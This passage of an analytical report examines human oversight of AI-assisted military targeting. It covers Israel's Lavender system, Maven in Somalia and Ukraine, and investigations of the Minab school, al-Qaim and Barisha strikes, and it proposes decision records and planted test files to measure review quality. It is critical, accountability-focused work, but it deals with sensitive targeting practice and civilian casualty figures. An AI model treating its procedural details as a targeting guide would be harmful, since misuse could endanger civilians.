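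The testimony on Lavender deals more directly with human review. According to Democracy Now!'s summary of Abraham's findings, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and a second tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked when people on the list were at home, usually at night with their families. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval in the early weeks of the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target, to make sure it was a man. Officers knew that the system made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases.

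Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, which 26 people could finish in one eight-hour shift. At twenty minutes each, the list would take more than 12,000 hours, or about two months of daily eight-hour shifts for the same 26 people.

The content of the check matters as much as its length. If 10 percent of the marks were wrong and the rate held across the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Most of the likely mistakes, such as a civil servant or a man who shares a name with a fighter, involve men. Confirming that the target is male can catch a phone that a militant has given to his wife, but it can't catch any of those. A reviewer could therefore perform the check perfectly and still pass most of the errors, and giving reviewers two minutes for the same check would have changed very little.

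The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its reply to the Guardian, which published the Lavender findings with +972, is the fullest official account of the procedure. A few days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information (UPI, 2024). The table compares the officers' testimony with the written statement from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

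| Question | Officers' testimony | The military's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that marks people as suspected militants | A database that cross-references intelligence sources |
| What does it produce? | Lists that officers could adopt as they stood | Information about operatives, but no list of people whom forces may attack |
| What must a person check? | In practice, often only that the target was male | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently |
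| How do commanders weigh civilian harm? | The army loosened its limits after 7 October | Commanders assess each target individually |

The two sides contradict each other in the first row, where the IDF states that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and the officers describe such a system. The remaining rows conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what people did under pressure. Those accounts can both be true of the same headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, noting that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

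A similar reading fits accounts of what changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF says that its legal policy on who counts as a lawful target stayed the same during the war. Fortune (2024), summarising Abraham, reports that the army had previously used such methods only against senior operatives whom it had assessed thoroughly. Both accounts can be true, because a state can keep its legal definition of a fighter and begin to attack many more of the people who meet it. There are then far more people to check than the old procedure could handle, even if no one has rewritten it.

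The testimony is worth taking seriously because six officers agree on details and had little to gain by admitting to reviews as short as 20 seconds. But they are anonymous and may have worked in the same few units, and the 20-second figure, the best known, comes from only one of them. Dozens of articles repeat it, but they add little corroboration because almost all of them trace back to the same interviews.

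Later work has mostly added analysis rather than new observations of reviewers. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, judges that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel had a limited role, and writes that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He adds that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Dorsey and Bo, who also work from the published reports, conclude only that such systems have the "potential" to constrain or exclude meaningful human involvement. The evidence on Israeli practice as a whole supports little more than that, though the testimony supports a stronger conclusion about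 some officers in the first weeks.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's reviewers face a different problem because the country is fighting on its own territory, mostly against soldiers and vehicles along a front line. Its fusion system, Delta, plots drone video, satellite images and reports from troops on a shared map. Outsiders know a fair amount about what Delta displays but very little about how users check that information.

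After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff used Maven to look for Russian equipment and sent the Ukrainians information they called "points of interest". According to Manson, they provided everything short of a target because the United States did not want to become a direct participant in the war. In one case, the Americans reported a mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

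Eighteen minutes is impressive for a launcher that may drive away, and it might well include a proper look by a drone. But the work was split awkwardly, because the Americans could see the evidence but formally nominated no targets, while the Ukrainians made the decision and may have received little more than a location and a description. If the vehicle had been a lorry with a pipe on it, each side could have believed the other was responsible for identifying it.

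Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, whose firm makes partly autonomous drones, said this is meant to protect civilians. An operator who watches live video until impact can notice civilians, such as workers carrying flour, but a crew that fires a missile at coordinates can't. However, these are manufacturers' descriptions of their own products, and Matviyuk also wants to use "the human element less and less" in the operator's job. Camouflage currently gives him a practical reason to keep people involved, but better algorithms would weaken that reason.

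### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

None of these accounts measures whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi (2026) tried to measure this with casualty data from Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars and the American news site The Intercept. Manson had reported that Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the joint article. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

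| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

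The change in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain because the counts are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. A gap of this size would appear by chance in roughly one comparison out of four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths even without algorithms. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes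 a separate investigation that used Airwars data from four countries and linked civilian tolls to American rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm commanders may accept.

The comparison can't show whether Maven prevented or added deaths, because the effect of the looser rules alone is unknown. Suppose the rules alone would have raised the toll from 25 deaths to 100. Maven would then have prevented 21. If the rules alone would have raised it only to 60, Maven would have added 19. Both cases end at the 79 deaths that Airwars counted.

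Dividing deaths by the number of strikes doesn't solve this either. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets faster, so Maven may have caused some of the additional strikes. Deaths per strike would not count that increase, but total deaths would include strikes that only the new, looser rules made possible. Those rules also covered the last months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even less clear.

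Shabibi's wording is more careful than the headline, which says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". He finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny quotes the article's admission that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. The lack of evidence is a reasonable answer to the advocates, who promised precision and should be able to produce some data, but it doesn't support the claim that Maven killed people. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the Somali figures don't support that either.

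The casualty counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces bomb targets in Somalia and that monitors can mistake one country's strike for another's. Airwars' archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, counts at least 91 civilian deaths in the whole campaign since 2007, including only incidents with fair or confirmed reporting. The four years in Shabibi's comparison alone add up to 104, so the comparison must use broader criteria or revised data. A stricter count might show a different rise.

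Official figures are no substitute. In the same archived summary, US forces confirm five civilian deaths. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document in which US Africa Command recorded 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia for 2018 and judged two credible. The Intercept also found signs that the command might be counting every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. If so, its records would hide the error when a strike killed a man wrongly identified as a combatant.

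Maven's first models had trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, which should have helped when the software was tried there. But Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating it, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and a senior Somali security official complained of too little intelligence on the ground to justify strikes, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. A model can find a vehicle in a video, but it can't replace an informant who knows whose vehicle it is. The early algorithms were crude even at classifying objects. In one case, Manson says, Microsoft gave up on finer distinctions and used only two classes, people and vehicles, which meant the labels couldn't distinguish a fighter from a child.

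Most of this predates the software that American forces used against Iran, so even a clear result from 2017 to 2019 would be weak evidence about the current system. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon could do this with its own records, but it would now be harder for outsiders. DeCamp (2026), in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, counts 106 strikes that Africa Command had acknowledged by early December 2026, and reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

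### Time, workload and the power to refuse

Workload is the best documented of the three because governments publicize their strike totals. More than 300 targets a day for a month is a heavy load for any system of review, whatever part AI played, but the size of the review staff is missing. At 300 targets a day, fifty reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have 80 minutes for each target, and five reviewers would have eight minutes.

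Only one direct report describes how long people spent reviewing a machine's recommendations, and it covers some Israeli officers in the first weeks of one war. It shows that reviews can last just 20 seconds, at least in places, even in a military with lawyers, written directives and a formal duty of independent examination. It doesn't show that reviews were this short on other Israeli systems or later in the war, and American reviewers may have had far longer. A median review time published by Central Command would be more reassuring than the current gap in the American evidence, which supporters of these systems sometimes treat as reassuring.

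In every account, a person has the formal power to refuse, but no account reports how often anyone used it. A low refusal rate would be ambiguous, since reviewers might approve nearly everything because the recommendations were good. The testimony on Lavender is more informative about how refusal worked. The army had approved the list in advance, so an officer needed no reason to adopt it. He could still reject a name, but to find a reason he would have had to search intelligence that nobody required him to open, while the next name waited.

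Refusal can also apply to a whole system. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend a targeting system in comparable missions until an independent reviewer has examined the data and the approvals. Commanders would object that an enemy could fake such evidence to switch the system off, and that staff would fall back on slower methods that also kill civilians. Both risks are real, but a short suspension limited to similar targets would reduce them. The proposal also needs people who can quickly establish what a strike hit. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

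## What investigations of strikes have shown

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school in Minab, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Investigators took months to find out why, and the Pentagon has not published their report. Such an inquiry also tests human control, because if people controlled a strike, an investigator should be able to establish afterwards what they knew about the target, what the software showed them and who could have stopped the attack. The same test applies to two earlier American strikes with a reported AI role, in al-Qaim, Iraq, in 2024 and in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019.

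### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school used a two-storey building that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on asphalt, and walls painted blue and pink. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website.

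On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Iranian state media announced at 10:15 a.m. that schools would close. Parents were collecting their children when the Tomahawk cruise missiles struck. Two hit the school and its grounds. An Associated Press analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

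By 11 March a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school as a military target. It isn't clear what kind of target. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on file as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot target in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the school was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

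Those officials, who were involved in the investigation, blamed an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. Other reporters have added to the list. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed a CNN report about alerts that commanders set aside. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) described the review that a planned target normally gets, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covered the gaps between databases. Nearly all of this information comes from anonymous sources.

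| Chance to catch the error | What reportedly happened | What remains unknown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the entry | Every entry has an agency that must keep it current, but this one kept its military label | Whether that agency was the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| An analyst's note from 2019 | The analyst logged changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main target database | Who else read the note | Los Angeles Times |
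| Alerts about old records | Commanders in a hurry set them aside | Whether the approver saw an alert for this site | Aydogan |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Central Command reviewed its targets before the war | Whether staff carried out this optional check | The Decoder |
| Last look, 24 to 48 hours before | Reviewers normally confirm that each target is legitimate | Whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images | Albergotti |
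| Civilian harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Whether a specialist would have noticed the school | Los Angeles Times |
| Approval | A three-star commander usually decides | Who approved this target and what the file showed | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The age of the data may not be the whole explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence was up by then, and an image from 2018 already shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, so the imagery was probably recent enough to show a school. According to CNN, much of the written intelligence on the neighbouring base was more than ten years old. Someone who reads "military facility" in the file and then glances at the picture may well mistake the school yard for part of the base.

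Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that working from outdated imagery was common, and that the first image is only the start of a targeter's job. Officers are supposed to compensate for old DIA data by checking it against newer imagery. The Decoder reports that staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the database. A tally of how often people checked the target would count each look as a review.

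CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed re-verification, and that commanders went ahead for the sake of speed. If their account is true, the alerts are the most damaging part of it. Analysts had updated records for mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until later. That order makes sense for finding missile launchers but works badly for civilians, because a building's use can change completely while its location stays the same.

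An alert is also less useful when much of the list has one, since a busy officer can no longer use it to pick out the targets to worry about. But the staff could probably have checked them all. If a fresh look at one site takes twenty minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 sites take 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 analysts. According to the New York Times, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies satellite imagery, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building their target lists. Some sites would have needed much longer, but the United States chose the day the war began, so Amoroso and colleagues would call any shortage of time induced scarcity.

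Specialists in civilian harm might have asked different questions. Teams of these specialists helped to draw up no-strike lists that included schools, and to check that targets were military (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90 percent. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that both the cuts and the decision not to involve the team in planning mattered. The team's review had become routine but was never mandatory.

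### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

In March, most accounts did not blame AI for the strike. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who compile target lists years before a war. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error.

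Albergotti goes further and argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because software can compare satellite images in fine detail and a simple internet search would have found the school. He is probably right. But in the procedure he describes, reviewers ask for a computerised comparison only after they notice an anomaly themselves, so the software is little use for finding changes they overlook.

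The officials who spoke in September attributed a larger role to AI. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear where the staff got this expectation. The result was apparently an error of omission. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract specifies.

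The September account deserves more weight because it comes from people who had seen the evidence. However, they could share only part of it, and their institution might want a supplier to take some of the blame. The two accounts are compatible, since analysts can fail to update an entry and operations staff can then trust the software to detect that it is out of date.

Maven seems to have helped rank the school as a target that people had identified years earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those recommended for the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* instead refers to an "AI-generated target list". It is hard to say how much the ranking mattered, because the Guard's navy was already high on Central Command's list and a staff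 using paper files might have chosen the same site for the same morning.

Nobody has yet explained how the ignored alerts fit with the misplaced trust in Maven. The alerts may have appeared in the target-development platform while other staff worked in Maven and never saw them, or the same people may have seen the alerts and assumed that Maven would catch anything serious. An officer who dismissed an alert had control and neglected it, in Wood's sense, while an officer who was never shown one had no control over that part of the decision.

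After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. They will probably prevent some mistakes. They also give staff a better reason to expect the software to catch errors, as staff wrongly expected in February.

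Members of Congress asked about AI almost immediately. Forty-six Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in early March, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. If so, they asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" In April, a group of Democratic senators asked whether officials had used AI in developing targets, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

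These questions were reasonable two weeks after the strike, but the Pentagon could answer the House letter truthfully and reveal very little. It could say that AI did not identify the school, because people had put the site on file long before, and that people had reviewed the target, perhaps more than once. The April question is better because "target development" includes the ranking. It would be even better to ask when somebody last compared the file with a current image, and what the approver could see about the file's age.

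### The unpublished report

After a strike, American analysts assess the damage in up to three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN that staff finished the first two phases for the Minab strike within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

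A US official told Cohen that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third phase, because the incident needed a body independent of every agency involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, because the DIA had supplied the bad data and would have been reviewing its own work. Cohen's sources replied that both could have happened at the same time, with the investigators using the DIA's analysis as evidence. They suspected that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. A third-phase assessment in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the DIA's director had lost his job.

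A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command, which carried out the strike, has held the report since then. The official said it was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. Meanwhile, Cohen's sources said, the command let only a handful of officers read the interviews with those involved, so people still planning strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

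More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October. A week later, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that his advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and it does not appear to have released the findings since. Both defence bills before Congress contain language meant to force their release.

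The fullest official judgement so far comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that American forces had failed in their obligation to "do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, based on the preliminary findings, is more cautious. It also finds serious violations of the duty to take precautions, but notes that a war crime requires an attack wilfully directed at civilians or launched indiscriminately, and that intent and knowledge are hard to prove. The alerts could be decisive, because a commander who knew that the record on this site was unreliable and attacked anyway is in a much worse legal position than one who did not know.

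The leaks suggest that investigators can establish a good deal about what happened, although Trump said in July that he doubted anyone ever would be able to. They evidently had the archive of satellite images, the target entry, the analyst's note and testimony from people who took part. None of the reports mentions a log of what Maven displayed about the site, who opened the file or how long they spent on it. Without such a log, investigators trying to determine whether staff relied too much on the software have to depend on what staff remember thinking.

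### Al-Qaim and the missing link to AI

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike in al-Qaim hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as the one civilian whose death the Pentagon had acknowledged. His brother had received a letter of condolence, dated January 2025, that did not describe the circumstances of the strike.

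Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said in the month of the strikes that machine learning had helped identify the targets. When asked about al-Rawi two years later, a military spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

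The second answer means that the first is almost no evidence about whether AI was used. A file that doesn't mention AI is evidence of its absence only if the file's author would have recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they examine whether a strike hurt civilians, but not the technology that helped select the target. If so, an investigator would find "no indication" of AI whether or not an algorithm had picked out the car.

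Even confirming that AI was involved would not explain al-Rawi's death. The published account does not establish whether the car was the intended target, or whether anyone mistook him for someone else. If Maven correctly identified a militia's car and al-Rawi happened to be walking past, the failure was in the collateral damage estimate or the last look before the attack. If Maven flagged a car that had nothing to do with a militia, the failure came much earlier. The US military, by its own statement, can't tell which of these happened, and neither can his family.

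Central Command credited AI with helping to choose a night's targets but could not trace that help to a particular strike. This may simply be because Moore was describing a technology programme, while the spokesperson was presumably working from a casualty file that someone else had written for another purpose. The NGA has since started putting a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The notice would help a future investigator only if it stays on the product when staff copy it into a target folder.

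### Barisha and a correct detection

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

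If this account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the detection was especially useful because the human observers had missed it. A test of precision and recall would count it as a success. The error came afterwards, when someone had to decide whether the people inside were a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have faced that decision, and the three men might have driven home.

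The commander had far less time than the planners of the Minab strike. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 27 seconds, and an unknown vehicle near a raid could carry fighters or a bomb. If this one had, the same detection could have saved the soldiers' lives. The shortage of time was inherent in the situation, and no staff officer could have removed it by shortening a list. Shabibi's description of an "AI-powered attack" therefore overstates the role of the detection, which a commander had to interpret and act on within moments.

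Outsiders have learned almost nothing about that interpretation from the inquiries. The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so for more than six years Barakat could not ask what the software had shown or how the commander had interpreted it. Nobody has said whether the officers who rejected his claim knew about the detection. A single book is also weak evidence for the sequence of events, which the unreleased review might confirm or correct.

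### Separating human error from AI error

People made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress the same year that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because the workforce was stretched. The drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 also followed a misidentification, and AI is not known to have played a role.

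The Belgrade strike shows that a strike like Minab could happen without AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI made Minab more likely. The school would almost certainly have survived if its database entry had been current, even with the same software. If the staff had used the old entry without Maven, the school might still have been hit, as the embassy was, though they would probably have prepared fewer targets and had more time for each.

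An example with invented numbers shows how software can add to the deaths without making an error. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 target entries are dangerously out of date. Intelligence analysts catch 40 of them, and a second check by operations staff catches eight of the remaining ten, so two wrong targets get through. The army then gives the operations staff a new program. They come to believe that it checks for old data, so they stop checking, and all ten wrong targets get through. The program works as its contract specifies, and the ten entries were wrong before anyone installed it, but eight of the ten strikes would not have happened if the staff had kept checking.

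An inquiry into the ten strikes can avoid choosing between "human error" and "AI error" by asking, for each check, who was supposed to do it, who believed that someone or something else was doing it, and why. An inquiry that had to choose would classify all ten as human error, correctly finding that people let the entries become outdated and stopped checking. But a commander who read only that verdict might discipline an analyst and leave everyone else believing that the program checks for old data. The label "AI error" would be worse, since it would excuse whoever dismissed an alert.

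The known failures in these three strikes occurred at different points. At Minab the data was wrong and several later checks failed to correct it. At Barisha the military apparently had the right data but misjudged it. At al-Qaim nobody outside the military can say where the failure was. None of the three strikes led to an assessment that people outside the command could examine. Al-Rawi's family received a letter without an explanation, and Barakat received a rejection.

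According to the Los Angeles Times, the administration demanded an overwhelming assault on Iran, which left less time to finalise targets. Senior people chose that pace before the war began, so it was neither an analyst's mistake nor a software fault. They could have asked how many of the records were out of date.

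## Which records would show that human control operated

No published account of the Minab investigation mentions a log of what Maven displayed or who opened the file. An army that wants to show that people controlled a strike has to record these details at the time of the decision, because memories fade and the same file may look different on the screen after a software update.

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an international commission that the Netherlands launched at the first REAIM summit, calls for audit trails throughout an AI system's life. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers compiled with 49 technical, military, legal and political specialists, recommends that staff log the targeting process. Neither includes a form that a headquarters could fill in for a single strike, but one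 can be built from these proposals, NATO's existing rules and the six dimensions of human control.

### A decision record for the warehouse

The table shows a decision record for the warehouse after a two-minute review, with invented details. The last column gives the source of each field. "Inferred" means that none of these texts explicitly calls for the field, but without it the dimension of control listed beside it would be hard to judge.

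| Field | Entry for the warehouse | Dimension of control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fusion program 4.2; developers retrained the detection model nine days ago and connected the phone data last month | Ability to predict the system | GC REAIM |
| Sources and dates | Database entry, six years old; drone video, this week; phone location, this afternoon, accurate to 150 metres | Understanding of the system | Boardman and McNeish, who include provenance in this dimension |
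| Screen | "Probable arms depot", three icons, ninth of sixty; dates appear only after two clicks | Understanding of the situation | GC REAIM for the output; a stored copy of the screen is inferred |
| Confidence | 75 percent; the reviewer could not remove a clue and see a new figure | Ability to influence the system | Inferred |
| Alternatives | The software offered no other explanation of the building; the reviewer could approve, reject or send back | Freedom of choice | Inferred from the AutoPractices Project, which wants screens to offer several options |
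| Reviewer and time | One analyst, ninth file of a two-hour session, file open for 1 minute 50 seconds | Time | Inferred |
| Independent checks | None; the analyst did not order a new image or look up the address | Understanding of the situation | Inferred from the AutoPractices Project, which recommends cross-checking |
| Dissent | A drone operator typed "could be civilian lorries"; nobody replied | Freedom of choice | NATO doctrine for formal advice; informal doubts are inferred |
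| Reasons | "Three sources agree. Fits the commander's priorities." | Understanding of the system | NATO doctrine, in general terms |
| Approval | Name, rank and time; the approver read the summary but did not open the file | Understanding of the situation | NATO doctrine for the decision; what the approver opened is inferred |
| Result | Building destroyed, no secondary explosions; an analyst corrected the identification five weeks later | Ability to influence the system in later strikes | NATO doctrine for the damage; the check of the identification is inferred |

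An investigator could judge from this record that control was nominal without knowing what was in the building. The reviewer was free to reject the target but had less than two minutes for a check that takes twenty, and had to click twice to see the clearest warning, the age of the database entry. The investigator could also see from the record that whoever designed the screen had left out the dates, and so would look beyond the reviewer.

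Whether people had control is a separate question from whether they were right. Suppose the reviewer had opened the old entry, ordered a new image, seen covered pallets at the loading bay and spent half an hour with a second analyst before wrongly concluding that the pallets held shells. The record would show real control despite the mistake. If the building had really been a depot and the reviewer had approved it in two minutes, the strike would have succeeded, but control would still have been nominal. An army that checks its records only after a disaster will miss cases like the second one.

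The software can fill in most of the fields itself, including versions, sources and times. It should also store a copy of the screen, because staff may be unable to recreate it later. The AutoPractices Project expects AI systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field, as they collect new data and the models learn from it. A version number alone may therefore not be enough to reproduce the 75 percent a year later.

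People have to supply the reasons and doubts in the record. The toolkit compares its proposed log to an airliner's black box, though the log could simply be a network connection to remote storage. It suggests recording events from the viewpoint of the people involved, and not necessarily the technical data. It also calls for AI that can explain its reasoning at the moment of decision and afterwards. These explanations are harder to rely on, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced its output. The stored inputs and outputs are therefore better evidence than an explanation the model generates later.

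Staff should keep the same record for targets they reject or send back. Otherwise nobody can compare how reviewers treated good and bad recommendations, or see that a reviewer saved a clinic by rejecting it as a target.

### Measuring control across a campaign

Overseers outside a headquarters cannot read thousands of decision records, so they also need figures for the whole campaign. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* calls for such metrics but proposes none. A headquarters could easily collect review times, workloads, and the rates at which reviewers reject or correct recommendations, but all of these can mislead.

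An average review time of four minutes can mean that a reviewer spent an hour on each of three files and one minute on each of the other 57. The median and the time for the quickest tenth of reviews would show this. But a file can also stay open for twenty minutes while the reviewer takes a phone call, so a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was examining the file. Counting how often reviewers open a source or order an image helps show whether they examined the evidence, but the count becomes less useful if reviewers learn about it and start clicking on everything.

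How demanding a workload is, measured in files per reviewer per shift, depends on what is in the files. Forty naval bases may take less thought than five warehouses. A headquarters can also lower the figure by letting software discard more candidates before anyone sees them. According to Airwars, the former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If nobody looks at the dismissals, reviewers have less to do because the software decides more. Staff could check the dismissals by having people review a random sample.

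The rejection rate is probably the least informative figure, though the most tempting to use. The table compares two headquarters whose reviewers reject 2 percent of recommendations.

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers reject | 18 | 18 |
| Good ones that reviewers reject | 2 | 2 |
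| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 132 |

A low rejection rate can mean that the software is good and the reviewers are alert, or that the reviewers let almost everything through. A commander can't tell which during the war, because nobody yet knows how many recommendations were wrong. The number of corrections is just as ambiguous, because changing "arms depot" to "warehouse, use unknown" counts the same as fixing the spelling of a street, although only the first change is important.

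### Planted test cases

A headquarters can tell these situations apart by planting files with known errors among the real ones. Given 50 planted errors of the usual difficulty, reviewers at headquarters A would catch about 45 and those at headquarters B about six. Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

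Planted files can also give a rough estimate of the errors that nobody caught. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 percent, and in the same month reject 48 real recommendations that later prove wrong. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 48 are 80 percent of the total:

48 ÷ 0.8 = 60 wrong recommendations, of which 12 got through.

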